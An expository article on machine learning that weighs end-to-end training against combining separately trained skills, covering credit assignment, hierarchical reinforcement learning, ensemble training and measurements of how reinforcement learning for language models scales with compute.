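# Declining returns from end-to-end training and the case for combining separately trained skills

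## What the argument claims

End-to-end training adjusts every part of a machine learning system together, using a single measure of success on the whole task. The alternative is to train several networks, or several copies of one network, separately, each on its own task, data or reward, and then combine them. End-to-end training has replaced older methods in speech recognition, image recognition and much of robotics. But some researchers argue that it brings smaller gains as tasks grow longer, because the training signal becomes sparser and good rewards become hard to write, and that combinations of separately trained skills may replace it.

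### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. An input goes in, such as the pixels of a photograph, and an output comes out, such as the word "bottle". To train the network, a developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong and low when it is right. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss fastest, and the training program moves every weight a little the opposite way. Then it does the same with more examples, often millions of them. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step of this gradient descent is

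$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

In its basic form the method needs a right answer for every example, and for many tasks nobody has one. Take a robot that must fetch a bottle from a shelf, open it, pour a glass of water and put the bottle back. No engineer can write down the correct command for every motor at every instant. Reinforcement learning gets by without that. The robot acts on a policy, a learned rule that chooses its next action from what it currently senses. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and a reward scores it: 1, say, if the glass is full and the bottle is back on the shelf at the end, and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the training program runs many episodes and changes the weights in proportion to

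$$R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t in situation s_t, and R is the reward for the whole episode.

R is outside the sum, so a successful episode reinforces the skillful turn of the cap and a pointless wave of the arm beforehand equally. Only averaging over many episodes distinguishes the two. Working out which of many earlier actions caused a success or failure is called the credit assignment problem. Outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, are also common outside robotics. Course slides from McGill University (2024) describe a drug-design program that builds a molecule block by block and receives no reward until the molecule is complete. For a language model, the actions are words or fragments of words, and an episode may be a long proof or a whole software project.

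### Why train everything together

Speech recognition used to run as a pipeline. One module cut the recording into short segments, another detected phonemes, and further modules assembled phonemes into words and words into sentences. Engineers built or trained each stage on its own. An end-to-end system makes all of this one learning problem, from sound to text. Suppose that a module f turns the input x into an intermediate result z, and a module g turns z into the output y. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the weights of f:

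$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_f}$$

The error in the final output passes back through g and changes f. The early module shifts towards whatever improves the final sentence, even if its output stops resembling phonemes. This requires every module to be differentiable, meaning that the effect of a small change can be computed all the way through. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) treats designers' care to keep every module differentiable as the hallmark of the approach.

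In a March 2022 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the standard reason for preferring a system trained end to end. One feedback signal adjusts everything, so gradient descent shapes all the parts to work together, and he expected the result to be much more efficient than many separate systems cooperating. The matching complaint about separately trained parts is that every hand-made interface loses information, and the losses add up along the pipeline. A phoneme detector that must output "b" or "p" discards the ambiguity in the recording and the speaker's tone, both of which a later stage might have used well.

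End-to-end training also has practical advantages. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue for modules in self-driving cars, but they grant that developers of an end-to-end system don't have to supply correct answers for each module. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, from early 2025, the developers of OpenAI's research agent Deep Research argued more bluntly that a system gets good at what its developers optimise, so optimising directly for the outcome works better than combining models that nobody optimised for the task. They were describing their own product, but the history of deep learning supports them. Deep learning took off with networks that researchers trained one layer at a time, and by 2017, as Glasmachers notes, most of the field considered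 those techniques obsolete.

Developers still split systems when they have to. Tortoise, a text-to-speech system from 2022, consists of four networks with separate training objectives. An autoregressive model, which predicts a sequence one element at a time, turns text into compressed codes for speech. A network called CLVP ranks the candidates by how well they fit the text. A diffusion decoder expands the best of them into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. The developer split the system because a single model would have needed too much memory and computing power. Sound at 22,000 samples a second is too long a sequence for a large model to process directly. By the developer's rough estimate, even a single model working on compressed codes would have needed a few terabytes of GPU memory, and a fully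 end-to-end model would have needed more computing power than existed on the planet. The split also let the developer upgrade CLVP without rebuilding the other networks, and trace many faults to individual components.

The developer never claimed that such a composite beats an end-to-end system that someone could afford to train, and set out rules for when to leave a model whole. Under these rules, splitting makes sense where it reduces the data a model must handle or puts the parameters where the data varies most. The parts should pass each other data that is as descriptive as possible, such as spectrograms rather than discrete codes. A model should not be split by category, with one recogniser for cats and another for dogs, because networks do better with divisions they find themselves than with ones people impose. Each part also needs a distinct purpose, because otherwise two models of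 a billion parameters in a row will mostly learn the same things and usually perform worse than one model of two billion.

Tortoise shows that modules can be worth their losses when computing power is limited. It is not evidence about whether end-to-end training weakens as tasks get longer. The rule about cats and dogs also makes it harder to argue for training a robot's skills separately, because "fetching", "opening" and "pouring" are human categories too, and all three involve seeing and gripping the bottle.

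### Three claims that can fail independently

The opposing argument has no founding text. Glasmachers came close in 2017 with a position paper whose central claim was that end-to-end learning, in its current form, will not remain the only way of training networks. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full statement, but it covers only walking robots. The argument, assembled from these and other sources, is that returns to end-to-end training decline as tasks lengthen, that rewards for long tasks are hard to design, and that separately trained skills can be joined well enough to replace a single objective.

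The claim about declining returns concerns a task's horizon, which is the number of dependent steps (or the length of time) between its start and its end. Gigliotti and colleagues hold that credit assignment degrades over long horizons, where the actions responsible for an outcome come long before it. Exploration also suffers. A robot that has never poured a glass gets no indication that fetching the bottle was useful. *h1* (2025), a paper on language models, describes the same problem as a vanishing signal, since very few attempts at a long task earn any reward.

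*Humanoid Horizon* (2026) compares training methods on 350 two-stage tasks for a simulated humanoid. End-to-end reinforcement learning completed both stages in 0.0% of attempts, against 80.4% for the paper's own method, which among other things starts training at different points of the task and controls when rewards apply. The end-to-end policy completed the first stage only 2.3% of the time, which fits the paper's diagnosis that sparse rewards do not carry back through a long task. But a hierarchical method, which divides the work between levels of control, finished only 20.8% of the tasks, while a curriculum, in which the difficulty rises step by step, reached 47.2%. The failure of a plain end-to-end baseline therefore does not establish that splitting the task is the solution. The remedy in *h1* is also a curriculum, in which a single model practises on gradually longer problems.

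The argument also needs a stricter definition of declining returns than usual, because every method does worse on longer tasks, including chaining skills together. For the argument to hold, an extra unit of end-to-end training must produce less improvement as the horizon grows, and less than the same effort would produce if developers put it into separate skills. Task length may even be the wrong variable. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and found that the main obstacle for models was how the steps of a solution depend on one another, rather than length itself.

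The experiments by Glasmachers have a similar gap. In one, a robot in a grid world with 24 reachable states and four actions had to plan five moves ahead. One module learned to predict what each move does, and a second learned to choose the moves. Trained together, they solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot settled into turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. When the prediction module learned first, from random moves, and the planning module learned afterwards, both learned without trouble. In another experiment, he stacked small modules on top of one another, and each extra module multiplied the training time by roughly ten. These results concern how many modules learn at once; the grid task was always five moves long. Glasmachers called the problems somewhat contrived, left his central claim unproven, and offered no general replacement for end-to-end learning.

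The argument claims that rewards are hard to design. An outcome reward for the bottle task is easy to state but almost useless at first, because an untrained robot never earns it. Developers can add rewards for intermediate progress, such as touching the bottle or turning the cap, a practice called reward shaping. They then have to decide how much each step is worth, and a robot that earns points for touching the bottle may simply keep touching it. Gigliotti and colleagues point out that the reward for a walking robot must cover stability, progress and safety all at once, and that balancing these is a problem in itself. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) that researchers were noticing a limit to what they could write a reward function for, and were turning to imitation learning.

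Language models have brought the difficulty back. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) notes that much of the work people want from AI agents has no result that a program can check, and turns to substitutes such as a second model that acts as judge. Bing Liu, head of research at the data company Scale AI, calls realistic training environments the whole field's bottleneck, a view that suits his employer's business. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Ngo (2020) raised a deeper worry that developers have no principled way to reward a model for doing well on the wide range of tasks it was never trained on, because any score measures performance on a particular task.

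That last worry applies equally to separate skills. Splitting the bottle task replaces one reward with four, and each has to account for the state in which the robot leaves things. Otherwise, a pouring skill could earn its reward for filling the glass even if it dropped the bottle and made the whole task fail.

The argument then depends on how well the skills can be joined. Gigliotti and colleagues find separate training attractive because a narrow skill trains quickly and reliably, and engineers can test it alone and add new skills to a frozen library, whereas a single policy needs retraining from scratch for each new ability. They also say that the transitions between skills remain fragile, and they present composition as an open research problem.

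Others doubt that combining separately trained skills scales. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune notes that attempts to combine building blocks of AI had used around six to thirteen of them, while dozens or hundreds may be necessary. He adds that combining that many would take an extremely large and dedicated team. Gleave thought it a bit unlikely that many narrow systems would together be far stronger than half of them. He linked the idea that they would to Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a set of services, which Ngo disputed. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on single operations only marginally improved performance on chains of the same operation, while training on the chains improved both.

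A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Returns might fall with task length while separately trained skills fail to combine, in which case nothing replaces end-to-end training and progress on long tasks becomes harder to achieve. Better judges might solve the reward problem without making credit assignment easier. Skills might combine well and still do worse than a single policy that keeps improving at every length anyone cares about. The two approaches can also be mixed. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) trained groups of networks with a setting that ranges from fully independent to fully end-to-end, and an intermediate setting sometimes worked best.

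### Three ways of combining skills

"Combining" covers three different operations, and success with one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The simplest way to combine skills is to run them in sequence. Each network stays unchanged, and a component called the orchestrator decides which skill acts next. The bottle robot's pouring skill would start with the bottle wherever the opening skill left it. In the standard options framework, each skill has a set of states from which it can start and a condition under which it stops, so a sequence works if every skill stops in a state from which the next can start. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) arranges this by training each later skill from the states in which the previous one succeeds.

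Gigliotti and colleagues want a robot to be able to switch between skills at any moment. A humanoid that has to jump while running could stop, jump and run on, but it would waste the momentum that makes a running jump better. They also describe a variant in which several policies act at once and an orchestrator weights their commands. In their example, a walking policy and a kicking policy share control of a humanoid. Walking initially has about 98% of the weight, and the orchestrator learned by itself to favour the kick only near the ball. They give no success rates, and they trained the kick as a correction on top of the finished walking policy, so the two skills were never fully separate.

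Stitching joins networks internally, so that layers or modules with different training histories run as one network. The layers that recognise the bottle might come from one network and the layers that move the arm from another. The first set of layers passes a list of internal numbers to the second. Two networks can do the same job but encode it in incompatible ways, so stitching may need an extra layer to translate between them.

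The remaining method merges specialists into one model. A specialist is a copy of a base model that developers have trained further on one domain, such as mathematics or coding. Weight merging combines the parameters of several specialists arithmetically, in the simplest case by averaging them. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a student model produces its own answers and learns to match whichever specialist covers the domain of each prompt. For the bottle robot, engineers would train four copies of one policy, each on a different skill, and then merge them into a single network. The robot would need no orchestrator to choose between networks, but its engineers could no longer take out the pouring skill to test it alone or replace it. Being able to test and replace individual skills was among the main reasons Gigliotti and colleagues gave for training them separately.

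## Theory: what splitting a task saves and what it costs

Suppose that engineers divide the bottle task into ten stages, from finding the bottle to putting it back on the shelf, and that an untrained robot gets through each stage half the time by chance. A real robot moving at random would do far worse, but one half keeps the arithmetic simple. If success at one stage is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing all ten is

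$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

With an outcome reward, the robot needs 1,024 attempts on average before it earns anything. The failures along the way teach it very little, and information theory can put a number on how little. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its outcome carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit. For p = 1/1024 the formula gives about 0.011 bits, because anyone could have predicted the failure in advance.

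In separate training, each stage has its own reward. An attempt at one stage succeeds half the time, so its outcome carries one bit of information, and the first success takes two attempts on average. One success at each of the ten stages therefore takes about 20 stage attempts. If a full attempt in end-to-end training ends at the first failed stage, it covers about two stages on average, so the 1,024 full attempts amount to roughly 2,050 stage attempts, about a hundred times as many. With n stages and a probability p of passing each, the expected number is 1/pⁿ full attempts end to end and n/p stage attempts separately. For twenty stages with p = 1/2, that is about a million full attempts compared with 40 stage attempts.

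The saving depends on extra work by the engineers. They have to write ten rewards, and to practise the seventh stage they must be able to put the robot in the situation that follows the sixth. The ten rewards are also where the extra information comes from. If the training program recorded which stage each full attempt failed at, an attempt would carry about two bits instead of 0.011, and nobody would have had to split the policy. (Rewards for intermediate stages have problems of their own, which the cases of reward design below illustrate.)

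### Why 1,024 is a worst case

The calculation assumes that the robot learns nothing before its first full success, and developers have several ways around that.

One is a curriculum that runs backwards. The robot first practises only the tenth stage. Once it has mastered that, it starts before the ninth, and so on back to the first. Every attempt then contains one unfamiliar stage followed by familiar ones, so the first success at each new starting point takes two attempts on average. If the robot mastered each stage after one success, it would need 20 attempts, or about 65 stage attempts counting the repeats. That assumption is generous, but the figure for separate training relies on it too. The total is more than the 20 stage attempts for separate training but far fewer than the 2,050 for practising the whole task from the start, and the robot still has a single policy and a single reward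 for the final result. Engineers must be able to start the robot partway through the task, but separate training requires this as well.

Pretraining can raise the odds of success before the robot starts learning the task. If it has already learned enough from other data to pass each stage 90% of the time, it completes all ten about once in three attempts, and each outcome provides 0.93 bits of information, close to the maximum of one bit. But full success remains rare if pretraining improves only some stages. With five stages at 99% and the other five still at 50%, the robot completes all ten about once in 34 attempts.

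A value function helps in a different way. It is an estimate, for every state s, of the reward still to come. After each action, the training program compares the estimate for s with the reward r that followed plus the estimate for the next state s′, and corrects it by a fraction α of the difference:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

After one full success, the state just before the end acquires a positive value, then the state before that, and so on backwards. A later attempt that fails at the ninth stage can still reinforce what the robot did in the first eight. Before the first success, however, every reward is zero, so a value function that starts at zero stays there. Learning then requires another signal, and a small penalty for every action is enough. States the robot has visited often acquire negative values, and a robot that prefers higher values moves on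 to states it hasn't tried.

So the exponential gap comes from searching blindly for a single distant reward. Few developers train that way if they can avoid it, and finding out how much of the gap remains in practice requires measured scaling curves.

### When every example has a right answer

Joint training can also fail without a sparse reward. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes a system that received k small images at a time, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down. An upward line counted as +1 and a downward line as −1, and the system had to output the product of the k values. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. When the only loss was on the final product, the system learned the task for one or two images but failed completely at three, even after 20,000 training steps. With an added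 loss for the direction of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

They explain the failure by asking how much the gradient depends on what the right rule is. If the gradient is nearly the same whichever rule is right, following it cannot lead to the right one. For inputs of dimension d, they prove that this dependence, measured as a variance, is at most

$$G^2 \cdot O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{d}}\right)^{k}$$

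where G bounds how strongly the system's output responds to its weights. For small k and large d, the bound shrinks exponentially as k grows. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear rule for labelling each one, which the line images satisfy only roughly. In the actual experiment, the researchers measured the ratio of signal to noise in the gradients and found that it became extremely small from three images on.

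Multiplying signs is an unusual task, however, because partial knowledge doesn't help. Someone who knows nine of ten directions still has only an even chance of guessing the product. In the bottle task, perfecting a single stage doubles the chance of full success from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, which still provides a faint signal. The successful system also had labels for every line and trained on both losses, so the experiment is better evidence for intermediate supervision than for training networks separately. Supervising the parts also leaves some difficulty, because the second network still has to learn how to combine them. In a related test, a network given 30 bits directly made no progress in learning whether a hidden subset of them contained an odd or even number of ones.

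Glasmachers ran a similar experiment with handwritten digits. He took a network that recognised them with about 99.3% accuracy and added the small modules from his other experiment on top, each of which only had to pass on its input unchanged. With one module added, accuracy was still nearly 99%, but training took much longer. With two, only 3 of 10 runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with three, only 1 did. With four, the weights hardly moved from their starting values. He argues that this happens because the gradient gives no useful direction while the later modules are untrained.

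He then repeated the test with well-trained filters already in the digit network, and the results were about the same. Pretraining one part did not help while the parts above it were still random. But some of the difficulty Glasmachers saw may come from his choice of module. Each module passed its input through four sigmoid units, whose response flattens at high and low values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that flat responses shrink the gradient, and that the problem grows with depth.

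Recent theory on language models makes it easier to tell intermediate supervision and separate networks apart. It considers a single rule that a model applies T times in a row, with each output feeding into the next step, as when a model writes out a solution token by token. The learner sees either every step of the correct solutions or only the final answers. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that a learner who sees every step needs a number of examples that does not depend on T at all, provided that the class of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns the rules can fit. From final answers alone, the number can grow in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) states the lower bound for the worst case as

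$$n \geq \Omega\!\left(\frac{dT + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where d measures the richness of the class of rules, ε is the error rate that the learner may have, and δ is the probability that learning fails. Going from ten steps to twenty roughly doubles the data.

That is a much milder penalty than 1/pⁿ, because this learner is given the correct final answer for every example and doesn't have to find one by chance. The data requirement grows even more slowly, at most with the logarithm of T, for classes of rules with a finite Littlestone dimension, meaning that a worst-case series of questions can force only a limited number of mistakes on a learner. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar logarithmic bound on mistakes for learners that receive their examples one at a time. Even with enough data, learning from final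 answers can be computationally hard. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* notes that this is true, under standard assumptions, for some simple rules, such as a linear classifier applied repeatedly, even where predicting the next step is easy.

The whole can also be easier to learn than its parts. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a class of rules that all give the same answer after two steps. Learning to produce that answer takes no examples, while learning the single step can take arbitrarily many, depending on the class. The case is artificial, but it illustrates that one reason to leave a system whole is that the task may not require every intermediate result to be right. *Clarifying RL*, an older Interconnects blog post, argues informally that end-to-end learning could in principle need less data because it only has to find the representations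 the task uses, though it acknowledges that modular designs needed less data at the time.

### Ten reliable stages in a row

Now suppose that training has gone well and each of the ten skills succeeds 95% of the time. Run one after another, they all succeed in

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

or 60% of attempts. At 99% each, the figure is about 90%. To get the whole task right 99% of the time, each skill has to reach about 99.9%. An end-to-end policy also has to get through ten stages, so it faces the same multiplication. But it has practised each stage from whatever situations its own earlier stages produce, and its reward depends on the complete run.

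The calculation again treats the stages as independent, and they seldom are. A wet bottle, for example, makes every gripping stage harder. Ten skills that each succeed 95% of the time would succeed together 95% of the time if their failures all fell on the same attempts, but only 50% of the time if no two failures ever did. Independence gives a figure between these limits. At 99% per skill, the limits are 90% and 99%, so the assumption matters less as the skills improve.

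Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, both at the driving-technology company Mobileye, used a similar assumption to argue for modules in systems that must almost never fail. A tester needs on the order of 1/ε examples to tell whether a system fails with probability ε or 2ε, because a much smaller sample may contain no failures. For a failure rate of one in a billion, checking a finished system would take hundreds of millions of examples, and they expected training to take several orders of magnitude more.

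A modular design can get by with less if several things must go wrong at once. Take a car that detects other vehicles by both camera and radar, so that it overlooks one only if both miss it. Call two failures z₁ and z₂ c-approximately independent if

$$P(z_1 \mid z_2) \leq c\,P(z_1)$$

so that one failure makes the other at most c times as likely. With T checks that must all fail, and the same condition holding for each check given the ones before it, the probability of an overall failure is at most

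$$c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

In their example, three checks each fail about once in a million and c = 1.1, so the probability that all three fail together is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can establish each check's failure rate with a few million examples, without waiting for a joint failure.

The weak point is c. Measuring it requires seeing joint failures, which are too rare to observe, so its value has to come from prior knowledge. If fog, for example, made two checks likely to fail together, so that one's failure raised the chance of the other's from one in a million to one in a hundred, c would be 10,000 instead of 1.1.

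The product also applies only to redundant checks. The stages of the bottle task are in series, so a single failure ruins the attempt, and the paper gives a different bound for that case. If the modules all work at once at least half the time, the system's failure probability is at most twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails even though every module worked. For ten skills at 99%, the first term is 20%. At 95% it is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the second term is close to zero, and give a sudden tire explosion as an example of such a failure. For separately trained skills, the second term also includes every bad handover from one skill to the next.

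### The best parts and the best whole

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the options framework, which describes such handovers. An option consists of a set of states *I* where it can start, a policy π that chooses actions while it runs, and a function β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For pouring, the set *I* might contain the states in which the robot holds the open bottle above the glass, and β would be 1 once the glass is full. A single motor command is also an option, which always stops after one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among commands and whole skills in the same way.

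A starting set either includes a state or doesn't, but real skills work better from some states than from others. A skill's 95% success rate is an average over the states from which engineers happened to test it. Suppose that each skill leaves the next in a familiar state nine times out of ten, and that the next skill succeeds only half the time from an unfamiliar state. Reliability after the first stage then drops from 95% to 90.5%, and the success rate for all ten stages from 60% to about 39%. That is below the 50% floor in the earlier calculation, which assumed that each skill is as reliable in the sequence as it is alone.

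Even skills that never fail can add up to a poor whole. Dietterich (2000) examined this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In his method, a programmer divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and the value of choosing a subtask has two parts:

$$Q = Q_r + Q_c$$

Q_r is the reward expected while the subtask runs, and Q_c is the reward expected afterwards, until the parent task is complete. The method seeks a recursively optimal policy, in which every subtask has the best policy given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best overall policy that the hierarchy allows, which is a higher standard. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets the program solve each subtask without regard to its context.

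Course slides by Zhang illustrate the difference with one of Dietterich's grid worlds. A robot starts in a room with two doors, the goal lies outside in the upper right corner, and the robot loses one point for every action. Suppose the nearer door is 3 steps away and 12 steps from the goal, while the other is 5 steps away and 6 from the goal. If the subtask is to leave the room as quickly as possible, its best policy uses the nearer door, and the whole trip takes 15 steps instead of the 11 it would take through the other door. More practice at leaving the room will not correct this, because the robot already does the subtask perfectly. Likewise, the fastest way to pour might leave a robot with a grip that makes it very hard to put the bottle back.

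Researchers have fixed this by adding a third term for what happens after the parent task ends, or by adding a reward for finishing the subtask in a useful state. With the right rewards, the best policy for the subtask is also best for the whole task. But those rewards have to be found, and the third term may take more data to learn accurately. The skill also becomes less reusable, because a robot that has learned to prefer the far door for one goal will choose the wrong door when the goal is on the other side.

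The hierarchy itself can also exclude the best solution, as it does with the running jump if it makes the humanoid stop between skills.

Despite these drawbacks, Dietterich's method reached a recursively optimal policy in three test domains much faster than ordinary Q-learning, which learns a single value for each action in each state without dividing the task. His method relied partly on removing irrelevant details from each subtask. Since it also learns values for the task as a whole, the robot could afterwards drop the hierarchy and choose each action by those values. This improved the policy, so dividing the task helped during learning even where it later limited performance.

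### Between separate and joint training

Dietterich's robot learned in parts and then acted as a whole. Training itself can also combine the two approaches, as Webb and colleagues showed in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*. They worked with ensembles, groups of M networks that all attempt the same task and whose outputs the system averages. Their loss was

$$L_\lambda = \lambda\, D(p \,\|\, \bar q) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D(p \,\|\, q_j)$$

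where D measures the distance between the correct answers p and a prediction, q̄ is the prediction of the whole group, and q_j is that of one member. At λ = 0 each network learns independently, and at λ = 1 only the group's answer counts.

With a budget of about 815,000 parameters, one large network had an error rate of 10.2% on small pictures of clothing. When the researchers divided the same budget among 256 tiny networks and trained them independently, the error was 16.3%. Training the tiny networks almost entirely as a group, at λ = 0.95, brought it down to 10.3%. For larger networks, on a harder set of images with 100 categories, the pattern reversed. These are the error rates in percent:

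| | 16 smaller networks | 8 medium networks | 4 larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (independent) | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| λ = 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| λ = 1 (end to end) | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

Full end-to-end training was the worst of the four settings in every column, and the intermediate setting was best only for the smaller networks. Webb and colleagues found that one of the large networks tended to learn the task early, which lowered the group's loss, while the others barely developed.

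Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, confirmed the failure on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Independent training did better for all eight designs they tried, with accuracies of 68.1% against 62.7% in one case and 56.3% against 42.7% in another. They traced the problem to errors that cancel. Two networks that should both answer 10 can answer 15 and 5 instead, and the group's average is still right. Joint training let these cancelling errors grow. The networks then depended on one another's errors, and removing a few networks did serious damage. The errors also cancelled less well on new data than on the training data. In their experiments the problem typically appeared only as training became almost fully joint, and they suggested exploring partial joint training.

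Webb and colleagues had already found a case where it worked. At λ = 0.99, the 256 tiny networks were as accurate as under full end-to-end training, and stayed so with more than half of them missing. A one per cent weight on each network's own answer was enough to keep the networks from depending completely on one another.

Ensembles are only loosely analogous to a chain of skills, because their members work in parallel on the same short task. A skill such as pouring can't do the whole job alone, so it is more like one of the tiny networks, which joint training helped, than one of the large ones. Neither study tested the nearest equivalent for the bottle robot, which would be to train all ten stages mainly on the final result while keeping a small reward for each stage.

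## Measurements: whether returns are declining

"Declining returns" can mean three things. A training run can flatten, so that using more computing power on the same model and problems brings almost no improvement. Progress can continue while each further gain costs more than the last. Or the method can stop producing abilities that models did not already have. Any of these can happen without the others. A developer whose run has flattened can start again with a larger model or better problems. Rising costs are easy to miss as long as budgets rise just as fast.

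The measurements below all come from language models.

### Where a single run levels off

The most detailed public curves come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. In most of their experiments, a model with eight billion parameters practised mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A correct solution earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The share of correct answers, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

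$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R_C is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In one set of runs, the team's own recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, a model achieves 50% of the possible gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that compute, 94% by four times and 98.5% by eight times. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it and adds only about 4% of the possible gain.

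Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half put the ceiling at 0.645, and the second half followed that curve closely. So single runs do flatten, and researchers can predict where, at least for mathematics problems. The prediction depends on the kind of curve, though. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74.

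The equation holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, so the ceiling is not a limit of end-to-end training in general. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, but made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model under the final recipe. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other refinements mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. A run that mixed mathematics with coding produced smooth curves for both, so training on the two together didn't stall.

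An experiment by Khatri and colleagues comes close to testing the effect of a longer horizon. When they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. The argument about credit assignment would predict the slow start but not the higher ceiling. However, the problems were no longer than before; the model just had more room to reason about them. The researchers did not test tasks in which a model acts many times before it gets a reward, leaving those to future work, so their curves provide little evidence about a long software project.

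Later studies have had trouble finding the ceiling. Limited resources kept the runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) too short to locate it, so the paper fitted only the stretch before the curve levels off. In that stretch, the pass rate rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. An S-curve is steepest about halfway up, so a developer can't work out from a short straight stretch how much improvement is left. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of theorem proving, the fitted ceiling moved by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped part of the data. They still used this estimate only to supplement long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and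 the domain tested.

### What the next gain costs

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning is becoming too expensive in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One panel plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning. The other plots it against inference compute, which the trained model uses to think about each question. Roughly a hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's curve for a later model, o3, fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold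 increase.

Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Others had estimated that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as inference does, Ord concluded that matching the gain from one GPT step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

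Developers could ignore this for a while because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once the two use equal compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached equal compute. Ord thought that other developers might manage one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 without adding much to their total.

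*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay Ord wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative earlier the same month, gives a reason to expect poor returns. During pretraining, a model learns from every token it predicts. Each token can provide up to 16 bits of information early on, and about three once the model predicts text well. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt for models of o1's generation, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guessed that an attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half runs to a million tokens, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token.

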